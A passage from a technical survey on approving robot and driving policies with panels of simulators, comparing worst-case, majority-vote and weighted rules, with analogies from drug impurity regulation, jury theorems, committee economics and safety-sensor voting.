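The bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial probability. Meeting this condition can require keeping unlikely models. If the four models above each began at 0.25 and the approver wants 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The fourth model, at 0.03, is then kept, and its estimate of harm can block an action on its own. The bound applies to single actions, which a guardrail would check while the system runs. Using it for a whole policy requires defining harm over the policy's entire period of use.

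No simulator on a panel of three matches the real world exactly, because each simplifies something. The worst-case rule can still support a single approval decision if at least one simulator scores the policy no higher than reality would. The lowest score on the panel is then no higher than the real score, so a policy that meets the criterion in every simulator also meets it in reality. That simulator can be wrong about everything else. On a panel of the altered race-car models, the version with reduced tyre grip would have protected the approver, because it was the only one that did not tend to underestimate the real car's deviations. The condition fails when every simulator scores the policy too high, as would happen if all of them were world models that turn failed grasps into successes.

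### Certifying an improvement over an existing policy

A new policy often replaces one already in use, so the approver may want to know whether it is better, whatever its absolute score. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, a preprint under review, apply the worst case to that difference. For a candidate policy π_1, a reference policy π_0 and a set C of plausible worlds, they compute the smallest gain,

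ℓ = inf over N in C of [J_N(π_1) − J_N(π_0)],

where J_N is a policy's expected total reward in world N, and inf is the greatest lower bound, which for a finite panel is just the minimum. If ℓ is positive and the true world is in C, the candidate really is better.

The success rates of policies X and Y from the previous section show how this differs from comparing lowest scores. X beats Y by 10 points in both A and B, so the smallest gain across those two is 10, despite their opposite verdicts. In C, X trails Y by 6 points, so adding C makes the smallest gain −6 and X is no longer certified. Comparing lowest scores would still favour X, by 55 to 45. The real gain is 10 points, so X fails the test here because of C's error, and the failure does not show that X is worse. Zhu and colleagues note more generally that a comparison that fails the test lacks sufficient evidence, and the candidate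 may still be an improvement. A positive gain also does not make a policy acceptable, because the policy it improves on may be very poor.

The guarantee is clearest when C is a statistical confidence set. The researchers sample every action in every state of the true environment and keep all worlds whose transition probabilities are close enough to the observed frequencies. The true world is then in C with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. If it is, every certificate computed from C is correct, even if developers design their policies after seeing the set. In an experiment, the researchers used one such set to serve 200 successive requests with 664 real queries, compared with 350,400 without sharing. Simulators from three different teams come with no comparable probability that one of them is right.

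For problems too large to sample in this way, Zhu and colleagues subtract two safety margins from the predicted gain:

certified margin = predicted gain − bound on the world model's error − estimation error.

Subtracting margins of 6 and 2 from a predicted gain of 10 points leaves 2, so the candidate replaces the reference. If the first margin were 9, the result would be −1 and the comparison would go to further checking. The researchers set the bound from past requests whose error they know. At a 5 per cent level, wrong promotions make up at most 5 per cent of all requests, but they can be a much larger share of the promotions. If the procedure promotes only one candidate in ten, half of the promotions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

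In a test on 11,520 requests, the method reduced harmful use of the world model from 5.10 to 0.30 per cent. The test worlds had 16 states and four actions, so the researchers could compute the true returns exactly. Separate tests on software tools used a single learned world model, so they are better evidence about the safety margins than about taking a minimum over several simulators. The number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so certifying an improvement half as large takes about four times as many.

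### A regulatory case: impurities in medicines

Drug regulators already use a form of the worst-case rule. Medicines contain traces of other chemicals left over from manufacture, and some of these may cause mutations and so cancer. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, which looks for mutations in bacteria, but an impurity is often too scarce or unstable to isolate for testing. ICH M7, a 2014 guideline from an international council that harmonises drug requirements, accepts computer predictions instead. *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* (Honma, 2025) describes it as the first international guideline to endorse such predictions as an alternative to biological tests in assessing risks to human health.

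Under the guideline, a company should get two predictions from different kinds of model. One applies expert-written rules about which chemical structures damage DNA, and the other finds statistical patterns in large collections of Ames results. If neither raises an alert, the company may treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without further testing. If the predictions conflict or one is unclear, approval is not automatic, and the company needs further justification, an expert review or an experiment such as the Ames test. Even an impurity predicted to be mutagenic can remain in the medicine if the company tests it and finds it harmless, or keeps the daily intake below a limit, generally 1.5 micrograms for lifelong use. A strict rule is easier to accept because a false alarm leads to a test or tighter controls, not a final rejection.

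The pair's accuracy is harder to establish. Honma reports that in 2014 the tools' sensitivity, the share of mutagenic chemicals they detect, was below 50 per cent for novel chemicals, and that average accuracy has since risen to about 85 per cent for many tools. He gives no sensitivity or specificity for the two models together, so his figures do not show how much the second model adds. Accuracy is also a poor substitute for sensitivity, because if 15 per cent of the chemicals in a collection were mutagenic, a tool that never raised an alert would be 85 per cent accurate.

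Single-tool figures still set limits on how well a pair can perform. Two tools together detect at least as many mutagens as the better one alone, and at most the sum of what each detects. *Screening for Ames mutagenicity of food flavor chemicals by (quantitative) structure-activity relationship* describes an older study by Ono and colleagues, which tried three tools on 367 flavour chemicals and found sensitivities between 14 and 39 per cent. Two tools at the top of that range would detect between 39 and 78 per cent of mutagens, so even in the best case they would both clear 22 of every 100 mutagens. The pair's specificity, the share of harmless chemicals it clears, cannot exceed that of the less specific tool.

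Expert reviewers may add evidence about any prediction, even when the two models agree, and must give a rationale for the conclusion. The guideline does not prescribe how they should do this. *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop* describes a 2016 meeting in Tokyo that Japanese researchers organised because scientists had not reached sufficient consensus on the process. Several groups have since proposed frameworks, and *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* argues that review can make predictions accurate enough to compare favourably with the reproducibility of the Ames test. That claim is about predictions combined with expert review, so it does not show how well the two-model rule works alone.

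The guideline also covers chemicals outside a model's domain, the range of structures for which its predictions are meant to hold. A result for such a chemical goes to the experts and does not count as a pass. Similarly, a driving simulator with no model of snow should not be able to pass or veto a policy for winter roads.

### The veto of a poor simulator

The main objection to the worst-case rule is that the least accurate simulator can determine the outcome. Suppose the approver adds simulator D, which fails 60 per cent of policies at random, to a panel of A and B. The false rejection rate rises from 0.278 to 0.711. The false approval rate falls from 0.01 to 0.004, even though D's verdicts carry no information about the policies. Under this rule, adding any simulator that sometimes fails policies will tend to reduce false approvals, so a reduction is not evidence that the new simulator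 is accurate.

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that maxmin is unreasonable because it judges an option by its worst case, and they discuss using a smaller set of distributions. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experimental finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Approvers can respond by controlling which simulators get a veto or by weakening the veto itself.

An admission test takes the first route. ICH M7 accepts any prediction tool that meets validation principles set by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the developer must document the tool's algorithm, domain and validation results. A panel could require each simulator to judge 20 policies that real trials have shown to be acceptable, and exclude any simulator that fails more than six. The probability of exclusion would be more than 99 per cent for D and about 2 per cent for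 a simulator with the running example's wrong-fail rate. The test would also need unacceptable policies, because otherwise it would admit a simulator that passes everything. The approver should fix the requirements in advance, because after a split they may be tempted to find fault with whichever simulator dissented. The obstacle, again, is that few policies have known real outcomes.

A plausibility filter instead uses recorded data to determine which world models keep a veto. The cut-offs β and α remove the veto from models that explain the data poorly, while every remaining model keeps a full veto. Bengio and colleagues tested their filter on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, where a reward above a set level triggered an explosion and ended the run. With α near 0, the filter kept many theories and rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare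 but the agent earned little. With α near 1, it kept few theories and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it behaved much like a simple average over all theories, sometimes doing worse on both safety and reward and sometimes better. The researchers list limiting the filter's overcaution as an open problem.

A filter can also remove the wrong simulator, because a good fit to past data does not show that a simulator is right about a new policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which a world model correctly predicts everything that happens under the current policy and is wrong only about actions that policy never takes. More recordings of the same policy would never reveal the error, but a new policy might take those actions.

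The approver can instead weaken the veto by ignoring the lowest score and applying the criterion to the second-lowest, so that one simulator cannot block a policy alone. With five simulators from the running example, this lowers the false rejection rate from 0.556 to 0.165 and raises the false approval rate from 0.00001 to 0.00046. With three simulators, it is the same as a majority vote. The change assumes that when only one simulator rejects a policy, that simulator is usually wrong. On the race-car panel, the approver would ignore the low-grip version and lose its protection.

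## Majority and other vote-counting rules

Majority vote is one of the k-of-n rules, which approve a policy if it passes in at least k of the n simulators. These rules give each simulator one vote, however accurate it is. Setting k = n gives the worst-case rule, while k = 1 approves a policy that passes in any one simulator. If all the simulators use the same criterion, a k-of-n rule is equivalent to applying that criterion to the k-th best score. A majority vote among three simulators therefore depends only on the middle score, and it gives the same decisions as ignoring the lowest score and requiring the other two to pass.

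If each simulator passes a policy with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(approve) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j simulators from n. In the running example, p is 0.10 for an unacceptable policy and 0.85 for an acceptable one. The false approval rate of a majority vote among three is therefore

3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³ = 0.028.

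The first term covers the three ways exactly two simulators can wrongly pass the policy, and the second covers the case where all three do. The last two columns of the table again assume 1,000 submitted policies, 200 of them unacceptable.

| Rule | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Unacceptable policies approved | Acceptable policies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator alone | 0.100 | 0.150 | 20 | 120 |
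| Any one of three passes | 0.271 | 0.003 | 54 | 3 |
| Two of three pass | 0.028 | 0.061 | 5.6 | 49 |
| All three pass | 0.001 | 0.386 | 0.2 | 309 |

Of the three-simulator rules, only majority voting lowers both error rates compared with a single simulator. The other two lower one error rate but raise the other.

An even number of simulators can produce a tie. With four simulators, rejecting ties gives a false-approval rate of 0.004 and a false-rejection rate of 0.110, so false rejections are more common than with three. Approving ties gives rates of 0.052 and 0.012, so false approvals are more common than with three. A fifth simulator brings both rates below those for three, to 0.009 and 0.027. Sorokin and colleagues recommend an odd number of simulators for reaching a consensus, although this makes no difference to their own rule, which counts a failure only if every simulator reports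 it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician. His theorem of 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. It has two conditions:

- each voter is right with the same probability, which is greater than one half;
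- whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.

The probability that the majority is right then rises towards 1 as the number of voters increases, provided that number is odd. This happens because, with more votes, the share that are correct tends to be closer to each voter's probability of being right, which is above one half. In the running example, a panel of nine would approve about 0.1 per cent of unacceptable policies and reject about 0.6 per cent of acceptable ones.

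For an approval decision, being right more than half the time overall is not enough. Suppose 80 per cent of submitted policies are acceptable, and each simulator passes 95 per cent of these but also passes 60 per cent of the unacceptable ones. It is right about 84 per cent of policies:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84.

If simulators each approve 60 per cent of unacceptable policies and err independently, a majority of three would approve 65 per cent of those policies, and a majority of 25 would approve 85 per cent. Adding simulators therefore makes the panel worse at rejecting unacceptable policies, which is what the approver most needs it to do. This could happen with world models that show a robot's grasp succeeding when it would have failed.

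A later version of the theorem deals with this by requiring each voter to be right more than half the time in each state of the world. For a juror, the states are that the defendant is guilty or innocent, and for a simulator, that the policy is unacceptable or acceptable. If simulators fall short on unacceptable policies, the approver can raise k. In a very large panel with the error rates above, about 60 per cent of simulators would pass an unacceptable policy and about 95 per cent an acceptable one, so a threshold of 80 per cent would separate the two. With only three simulators, requiring all of them to pass the policy reduces false approvals from 65 to 22 per cent but raises false rejections from under 1 to 14 per cent.

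The independence condition is harder to satisfy, because common causes such as shared training data make simulators err together. Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's conditions. Independence is plausible only if we hold the voters' circumstances fixed, including their shared evidence and sources of confusion. But in some circumstances, most voters will be wrong.

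Suppose each simulator correctly judges 90 per cent of the policies that depend on dry roads but only 30 per cent of those that depend on wet roads, and that a tenth of policies depend on wet roads. A majority of three simulators is then correct on about 90 per cent of all policies, compared with 84 per cent for one simulator. Accuracy peaks at about 91 per cent with seven simulators and then falls back towards 90, because very large panels are almost certain to be right about the dry-road policies and wrong about the rest. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes the claim that very large groups are infallible as untenable, and the claim that larger groups do better as more defensible.

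### Committees that approve projects

Condorcet's theorem concerns the chance of being right, and treats all mistakes alike. Two economists, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, instead looked for the number of approvals that would earn an organisation the most money. In their model, a good project earns z_1, a bad one loses z_2, and a share α of proposed projects is good. Leaving aside the cost of evaluation, the best k maximises

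P(approve | good) − β × P(approve | bad), with β = (1 − α)z_2 / (αz_1).

The loss ratio β is the loss from approving a bad project divided by the loss from rejecting a good one, multiplied by the odds that a project is bad. If β is 1 and members make both kinds of mistake equally often, a majority vote is best. When bad projects become more common or more harmful, β rises, and the best k rises or stays the same.

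Requiring unanimity instead of a majority can cause many more false rejections than it prevents false approvals. In the running example, requiring the third pass prevents 5.4 false approvals per 1,000 policies but causes 260 more false rejections. It is worthwhile only if a false approval is at least 48 times as bad as a false rejection.

An approver who adds simulators should also reconsider k. Sah and Stiglitz find that the best k rises with the size of the committee, but by less than the number of members added. If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, the best k rises by about half the number added, and the best rule moves closer to a majority as the committee grows or its members become more accurate. These results come from an approximation that treats k and the committee size as continuous, so they are a better guide for large committees than for a committee of three.

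An approver can save computing time by running the simulators in sequence and stopping once the decision is settled. Sah and Stiglitz compare committees, in which every member evaluates every project, with two kinds of organisation that evaluate in sequence. In a hierarchy, a project moves up a level only if the level below approves it, so approval must be unanimous and the first rejection ends the process. In a polyarchy, any one unit can approve a project, and the next unit evaluates it only after a rejection. For the running example's mix of policies, running the simulators in sequence reduces the average number needed per policy from three to 2.28 under the worst-case rule and 1.48 when any one pass is enough. A majority vote needs 2.24, because the third simulator runs only when the first two disagree. The decisions are the same as if every simulator had run, but the approver has less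 evidence about how often the simulators disagree.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. This judgment does not carry over directly to safety approvals, where the harm from a bad project can far exceed the benefit from a good one.

Two assumptions in the committee model also fit simulators imperfectly. The first is that members share a goal, so under certain conditions each does best to report honestly, whatever the others do. A team that sells its simulator to the developer whose policy is being tested may have a different goal. The second is that members cannot share everything they know, so in Sah and Stiglitz's model they pass on only a yes or a no. The teams on a simulator panel can exchange scores and logs, so they have less reason to reduce each simulator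 to a single vote.

### Voting among safety sensors

Chemical plants use vote counting to decide when to shut down automatically. A shutdown system can fail by not performing on demand or by performing without a demand, as Lundteigen and Rausand describe in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. The first failure is a missed hazard, which corresponds to a false approval, and the second is a needless shutdown, which corresponds to a false rejection.

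Suppose a plant runs only while current flows through a switch. The switch cannot stop the plant in an emergency if its contacts weld together, and it stops the plant for no reason if it breaks open. With two switches in series, either one can cut the current. This arrangement, called one-out-of-two, can still stop the plant if one switch welds shut, but it causes twice as many needless shutdowns as a single switch, according to Instrumentation Tools' *1oo2 Voting Architecture*. If both switches must open to stop the plant, needless shutdowns become much rarer, but Instrumentation Tools' *2oo2 Voting Architecture* puts the chance of missing a hazard at twice that of one switch.

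The binomial formula gives these results approximately. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) uses 0.033 as the average probability that a single device fails when needed. If failures are independent and every switch has that probability of being stuck, then

P(one-out-of-two misses a hazard) = 0.033² ≈ 0.001,

P(two-out-of-two misses a hazard) = 1 − 0.967² ≈ 0.065,

P(two-out-of-three misses a hazard) = 3 × 0.033² × 0.967 + 0.033³ ≈ 0.003.

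Two-out-of-three voting misses about three times as many hazards as one-out-of-two. It also causes three times as many needless shutdowns as two-out-of-two, because any of three pairs of switches can fail together (Instrumentation Tools, *2oo3 Voting Architecture*). It still does better than a single switch on both counts, like the majority vote in the running example. The trade magazine PTQ (2024) also reports that two-out-of-three improves both error rates but is no better than one-out-of-two at catching hazards or two-out-of-two at avoiding needless shutdowns.

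Safety engineers count votes to stop, whereas an approval rule counts votes to go ahead. Rejecting a policy that fails in at least m of n simulators is the same as approving one that passes in at least n − m + 1. A one-out-of-two shutdown rule therefore corresponds to the worst-case rule, which requires a policy to pass in both simulators, and a two-out-of-two shutdown rule corresponds to approving a policy that passes in either. Two-out-of-three is the same rule whether the votes counted are to stop or to go ahead.

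The process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, requires engineers to specify a rate of needless shutdowns, but Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, observes that they are often preoccupied with missed hazards and unfamiliar with this rate. The comparison with simulators is limited. Maintenance staff can find and replace a stuck switch, but a simulator that wrongly passes a policy may be working exactly as its makers intended, and may wrongly pass every similar policy.

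### Digital siblings

Research on driving combines simulators for a different purpose, to find failures worth investigating. Biagiola and colleagues call their two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, digital siblings because neither is a replica of the vehicle whose behavior they want to predict. A search program looked for difficult roads in each simulator separately. The researchers then ran each road in the other simulator too, so that both faced the same tests. The search produced 10,260 roads across all the driving models.

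The researchers grouped the roads by their number of bends and the sharpness of their tightest bend. For each group, they calculated the share of roads on which the car left its lane in each simulator and multiplied the two shares. In one group, with three bends, the car never failed in BeamNG but did in Udacity, so the product was 0. The car did not fail on these roads in the digital twin either. In another group, with one bend, the car failed every time in both simulators, so the product was 1, but in the digital twin it failed on half of these roads.

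To test how well the products predicted failure, the researchers counted a group as a failure if the car left the lane at least once in the twin. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is at most 1 and is higher when a method finds more of the real failures with fewer false alarms. The two siblings together scored higher than either simulator alone in four of six combinations of network and image type, and between the two simulators in the other two. The differences were modest, with the largest gain over the better simulator being from 0.586 to 0.641 and the largest loss from 0.774 to 0.742.

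This supports using both simulators, but not multiplication in particular, because the researchers did not compare it with an average or a maximum on the same failure data and left other ways of combining simulators to future work. A correlation or a precision-recall curve also depends on which roads have higher scores than others, so it can look good when all the scores are too low, whereas an approval criterion depends on how high the scores are. If a policy fails on 30 per cent of roads in each simulator, the product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The policy would meet a limit of 10 per cent even though its failure rate in each simulator is three times that limit, and a third simulator with the same result would reduce the product to under 3 per cent.

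### Searching in several simulators at once

Searching in each simulator separately wastes time on roads that are difficult in only one. Sorokin and colleagues therefore built MultiSim, which runs every candidate road in two simulators during the search. It favours roads that differ in shape from those already found and that make the car stray far from the lane centre, by similar distances, in both simulators. At the end, it keeps the roads on which the car failed in both.

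The researchers ran a sample of the failures five times each in the simulator they had left out of the search, and counted a failure as confirmed only if the car failed every time. On average, 70 per cent of MultiSim's failures were confirmed, compared with 47 per cent of those found by searching in a single simulator.

Part of this difference comes from how failures were checked. Failures from a single-simulator search had to recur in both of the remaining simulators, whereas MultiSim's had already occurred in two and had to recur in only one more. If each further simulator independently confirmed 69 per cent of failures from both kinds of search, the single-simulator figure would be 0.69², or about 47 per cent, even if the roads were equally good. The researchers' version of digital siblings is a closer comparison because its failures also had to recur in only one more simulator. It scored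 65 per cent, although MultiSim often found more confirmed failures in total.

The averages hide large differences between driving models. When MultiSim searched in BeamNG and Donkey, Udacity confirmed 99 per cent of the failures for Dave-2 and 98 per cent for ViT, but only 25 per cent for TCP. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80 per cent of failures confirmed. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that BeamNG and Donkey differ more in physics, while BeamNG and Udacity differ more in what the camera sees, so each pair suits models with different weaknesses. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, an approver can use tests on earlier policies to identify the best panel only if the new policy is likely to fail for similar reasons.

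A simulator in which cars often leave the road will also have a high confirmation rate, because it will confirm most failures, real or not. The car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the cars in the other simulators, which the researchers think may explain the many failures that occurred only there. To detect this problem, a tester would also need to run the simulator on roads where the car should succeed.

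Neither study used driving on a real road as its reference. In the digital siblings study, the researchers used the Donkey simulator as the digital twin, relying on earlier work that found the steering of three driving models in Donkey statistically indistinguishable from their steering in a small physical car. In the MultiSim study, Donkey is an ordinary member of the panel, and the researchers make no assumption about how realistic any of the three simulators is. They count a failure as confirmed when three simulators agree on it.

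MultiSim can also predict disagreement before simulating a road. The researchers trained a classifier on roads from earlier searches, about half of which had produced conflicting verdicts, and had MultiSim skip any road with a predicted probability of disagreement above 70 per cent. The classifier's F1 scores were between 74 and 83 per cent. For TCP, the average number of confirmed failures per search rose from 4.1 to 8.3, and the confirmation rate rose from 26 to 44 per cent. The other two models gained little, and for Dave-2 the confirmation rate fell from 98.5 to 92.9 per cent. The predicted disagreements for Dave-2 were mostly on borderline roads, between those the car clearly passed and those it clearly failed. A search for certain failures can skip these roads, but they may determine whether a policy meets its criterion.

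### Why a conservative bug report is a lenient approval

Biagiola and colleagues ignore any failure on which their simulators disagree. This is a conservative way to report bugs, but it would be lenient as an approval rule because a policy would need to pass in only one simulator (k = 1). In the running example, the false approval rate under this rule is 27 per cent with three simulators, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten. A developer who could choose the simulators could keep adding them until the policy passed in one.

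Some of the ignored failures may be real. In BeamNG, Dave-2 occasionally moved into the left-hand lane when a very short stretch of road led into a left turn. In the Donkey run that Sorokin and colleagues show for comparison, it stayed in its lane. They did not establish whether the driving model or the simulator was at fault, and their method does not require this because it leaves such roads out of its results. An approver who also left them out would be assuming that BeamNG was at fault.

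The rule becomes even more lenient if the approver applies it road by road. Suppose a policy must complete ten roads without a failure. It fails road 1 in simulator A, road 2 in B and road 3 in C, and passes everywhere else. The policy therefore fails the full test in every simulator, and even an approver who required a pass in only one simulator would reject it. But it fails no single road in all three, so an approver who counts only agreed failures finds none and approves the policy.

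### When the order of voting changes the result

The result of a majority vote also depends on this choice. Suppose a delivery robot must avoid collisions and arrive on time, and it passes overall in a simulator only if it does both.

| | Avoids collisions | Arrives on time | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | pass | pass | pass |
| Simulator B | pass | fail | fail |
| Simulator C | fail | pass | fail |
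| Majority | pass | pass | fail |

The policy is approved if the panel votes on each criterion separately, because it passes both by two votes to one, but it loses by the same margin if the panel votes on the overall verdicts. With a third criterion, such as staying within an energy limit, each simulator could fail the policy on a different criterion. The policy would then win all three votes on the criteria even though no simulator had passed it overall.

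Voting by criterion can approve a policy that voting on overall verdicts rejects, but the reverse cannot happen. If most simulators pass a policy overall, those same simulators pass it on every criterion, so it also wins a majority on each one. Under the worst-case rule, the two methods always agree, because both require every simulator to pass the policy on every criterion.

Voting by criterion can still be more accurate. If each of three simulators is wrong about each criterion 10 per cent of the time, and all these errors are independent, voting by criterion rejects 5.5 per cent of policies that meet both criteria, while voting on overall verdicts rejects 9.5 per cent. Voting by criterion approves policies that meet only one criterion slightly more often, at 2.7 per cent compared with 2.3 per cent.

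That advantage depends on treating the criteria as separate questions, but a robot's speed affects both. In simulator B, the robot may drive slowly, avoiding collisions but arriving late, while in C it may drive fast, arriving on time but hitting something. B and C then both predict that the policy cannot be both safe and punctual, and only A predicts the behaviour that a vote by criterion would approve. An approver should choose the order of voting before seeing the results, since these six verdicts can justify either decision.

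## Weighting simulators by accuracy or plausibility

Vote counting treats all simulators alike, even if the approver knows that one is much more accurate than the rest. A weighted rule gives the better simulator's verdicts more influence. The running example can show how much more if simulator A is improved so that it wrongly passes 2 per cent of unacceptable policies and wrongly fails 5 per cent of acceptable ones, while B and C keep their rates of 10 and 15 per cent.

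### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Let c_1 be the cost of a false approval and c_2 the cost of a false rejection. Given the panel's verdicts v, approving has the lower expected cost if

P(unacceptable | v) × c_1 < P(acceptable | v) × c_2.

By Bayes' theorem, this is the same as

P(v | acceptable) / P(v | unacceptable) > (c_1 / c_2) × P(unacceptable) / P(acceptable).

The right-hand side is the loss ratio. The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable these verdicts are for an acceptable policy than for an unacceptable one. If the simulators err independently, the approver can calculate the likelihood ratio for each verdict and multiply them.

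| | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5 | 0.05 / 0.98 ≈ 0.051 |
| Simulator B or C | 0.85 / 0.10 = 8.5 | 0.15 / 0.90 ≈ 0.167 |

The products for the possible results are:

| Verdicts | Product |
|---|---|
| All three pass | 3,432 |
| A and one other pass | 67 |
| B and C pass, A fails | 3.7 |
| Only A passes | 1.3 |
| Only B or only C passes | 0.07 |
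| All three fail | 0.001 |

Suppose the loss ratio is 10. With 200 unacceptable policies in every 1,000, a false approval is then 40 times as bad as a false rejection. Only the first two products exceed 10, so the best rule is to approve a policy if A and at least one other simulator pass it.

| Rule | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Unacceptable policies approved | Acceptable policies rejected |
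|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.020 | 0.050 | 4 | 40 |
| Majority | 0.0136 | 0.035 | 2.7 | 28 |
| A and at least one other | 0.0038 | 0.071 | 0.8 | 57 |
| All three pass | 0.0002 | 0.314 | 0.04 | 251 |

If each false approval counts as 40 false rejections, the weighted rule's errors are equivalent to about 88 false rejections per 1,000 policies, compared with 137 for the majority rule, 200 for A alone and about 250 for the worst-case rule. The best rule can change with this loss ratio. A plain majority is best between 1.3 and 3.7, even though A is the better simulator, and between 67 and 3,432 the best rule is to require all three simulators to pass the policy.

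Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms, a pass from A adds 3.86 and a fail subtracts 2.98, while a pass from B or C adds 2.14 and a fail subtracts 1.79. The approver approves if the total exceeds log 10, or 2.30. The economists Nitzan and Paroush derived weights of this kind in 1982 for voters who are right with the same probability p whichever option is correct. Each vote then has the weight

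log(p / (1 − p)).

A voter who is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker voters to outweigh the stronger one. A voter who is right half the time has a weight of zero.

The formula also removes the veto that simulator D, which fails policies at random, had under the worst-case rule. D passes acceptable and unacceptable policies equally often, so both of its likelihood ratios are 1 and its verdicts do not affect the result.

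### Where weights come from

Past accuracy is the most direct source for a simulator's weight. The approver runs each simulator on policies that have already been through real trials, calculates its rates of wrong passes and wrong fails, and puts both into the formula.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a related method for human experts who answer with ranges. Before the real questions, experts answer test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each quantity, they give a low, a middle and a high value. They think the quantity has a 5 per cent chance of falling below the low value and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the high one. The analyst then scores each expert on calibration, which measures how well the true answers fit the stated percentages, and information, which measures how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or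 zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

An approver could score simulators this way by having each predict a 90 per cent range for the real success rate of each of 20 policies. About 18 of a simulator's ranges should contain the real rate. If only ten do, the ranges are too narrow, because a well-calibrated simulator would do that badly less than once in 100,000 tests. A simulator that always predicted "between 0 and 100 per cent" would always contain the real rate in its range, but it would get little weight because its information score would be low.

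Bayesian model averaging derives weights from how well each model explains recorded data. Hill, Watters and colleagues (2007), in *Model uncertainty in the ecosystem approach to fisheries*, give the underlying formula. For a model H and data D,

P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(D | H).

The first factor on the right is the model's probability before anyone looks at the data, and the second is the probability the model assigns to the data. The approver rescales the products to add up to 1 and uses them as weights to average the models' predictions.

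Hill and colleagues describe an early use off north-western Australia, where two valuable fish species had declined and two cheap ones had increased after trawling. In one model, fishing alone caused these changes. In a second, the cheap species harmed the valuable ones, in a third, the valuable species harmed the cheap ones, and in a fourth, trawling destroyed the valuable species' habitat. In the mid-1980s the two best-supported models were about equally probable. By 1990, after experimental fishing, the habitat model was the most probable, which suggested replacing trawls with traps.

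Bayesian weights can become extreme because the probabilities of separate observations multiply. If one model makes each of 100 observations 10 per cent more probable than its rival does, the data favour it by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000 to 1. But if the observations overlap so much that they are equivalent to only ten independent ones, the correct figure is 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6 to 1, and the rival keeps a weight of 28 per cent instead of almost none. In *Management strategy evaluation*, Punt, Butterworth and colleagues advise against statistical weights unless scientists trust the calculation of P(D | H), the probability of the data given a hypothesis. They note that scientists often cannot trust it, because it assumes the data are more independent than they are. Video frames from a single drive would raise the same problem.

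When the data cannot determine the weights, people judge plausibility directly. *Tips and tricks in designing management procedures* (Rademeyer, Plagányi and Butterworth, 2007) describes a method in which committee members independently propose numerical weights and then debate them until they agree. Rademeyer and colleagues call this approach practical because formal statistical methods can rarely supply weights for all the tests.

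### Separate evidence or rival theories

Weighting simulators by accuracy means multiplying their likelihood ratios. This treats each simulator as a separate piece of evidence, so two passes support a policy more strongly than one. Model averaging uses plausibility weights instead. It treats the simulators as rival theories, one of which is right, and weights each by its probability of being the right one.

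The same verdicts can lead to opposite decisions depending on whether the simulators are weighted by accuracy or plausibility. Suppose a policy passes in two simulators of the original panel and fails in the third, and every simulator has error rates of 10 and 15 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 8.5 × 8.5 × 0.167, or about 12. Since acceptable policies outnumber unacceptable ones by four to one, the odds that this policy is acceptable are 48 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. If the three simulators are instead equally plausible theories, the probability is two thirds. An approver who considers a false approval 40 times as bad as a false rejection needs a probability of at least 97.6 per cent, and would therefore approve the policy under the first calculation and reject it under the second.

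The choice depends on why the simulators disagree. If each makes its own occasional mistakes, the first calculation is appropriate. But if two teams assume good tyre grip on wet roads and the third assumes poor grip, the two passes rest on the same assumption, and what matters is how probable that assumption is.

### What an average can hide

Averaging is safest when the models roughly agree. Hill and colleagues describe a study that fitted 12 models to each of three overfished stocks and averaged those that gave usable results. These models mostly gave similar estimates, so the averages were informative.

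Orange roughy, a deep-sea fish caught off Namibia, were a harder case. Catches had fallen, and scientists considered four explanations, including overfishing and fish dispersing for other reasons. Together, the models implied that the stock was either heavily depleted or lightly fished. Averaging the models would have implied a moderately depleted stock, which matched neither possibility. Hill and colleagues cite Burnham and Anderson's warning against averaging models with definite, different interpretations, and add that the warning matters most when the models imply different actions.

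A weighted average of success rates can hide one simulator's prediction of serious harm. Suppose three simulators with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a delivery robot success rates of 98, 97 and 40 per cent. The weighted average is 91.9 per cent, which meets an approval criterion of 90 per cent. A second robot that scores 92 per cent in all three simulators has almost the same average. But suppose the first robot's failures in the third simulator are collisions with people, each assigned a loss of 100, while all other failures by either robot are late deliveries with a loss of 1. The expected loss over 100 deliveries is then about 602 for the first robot and 8 for the second.

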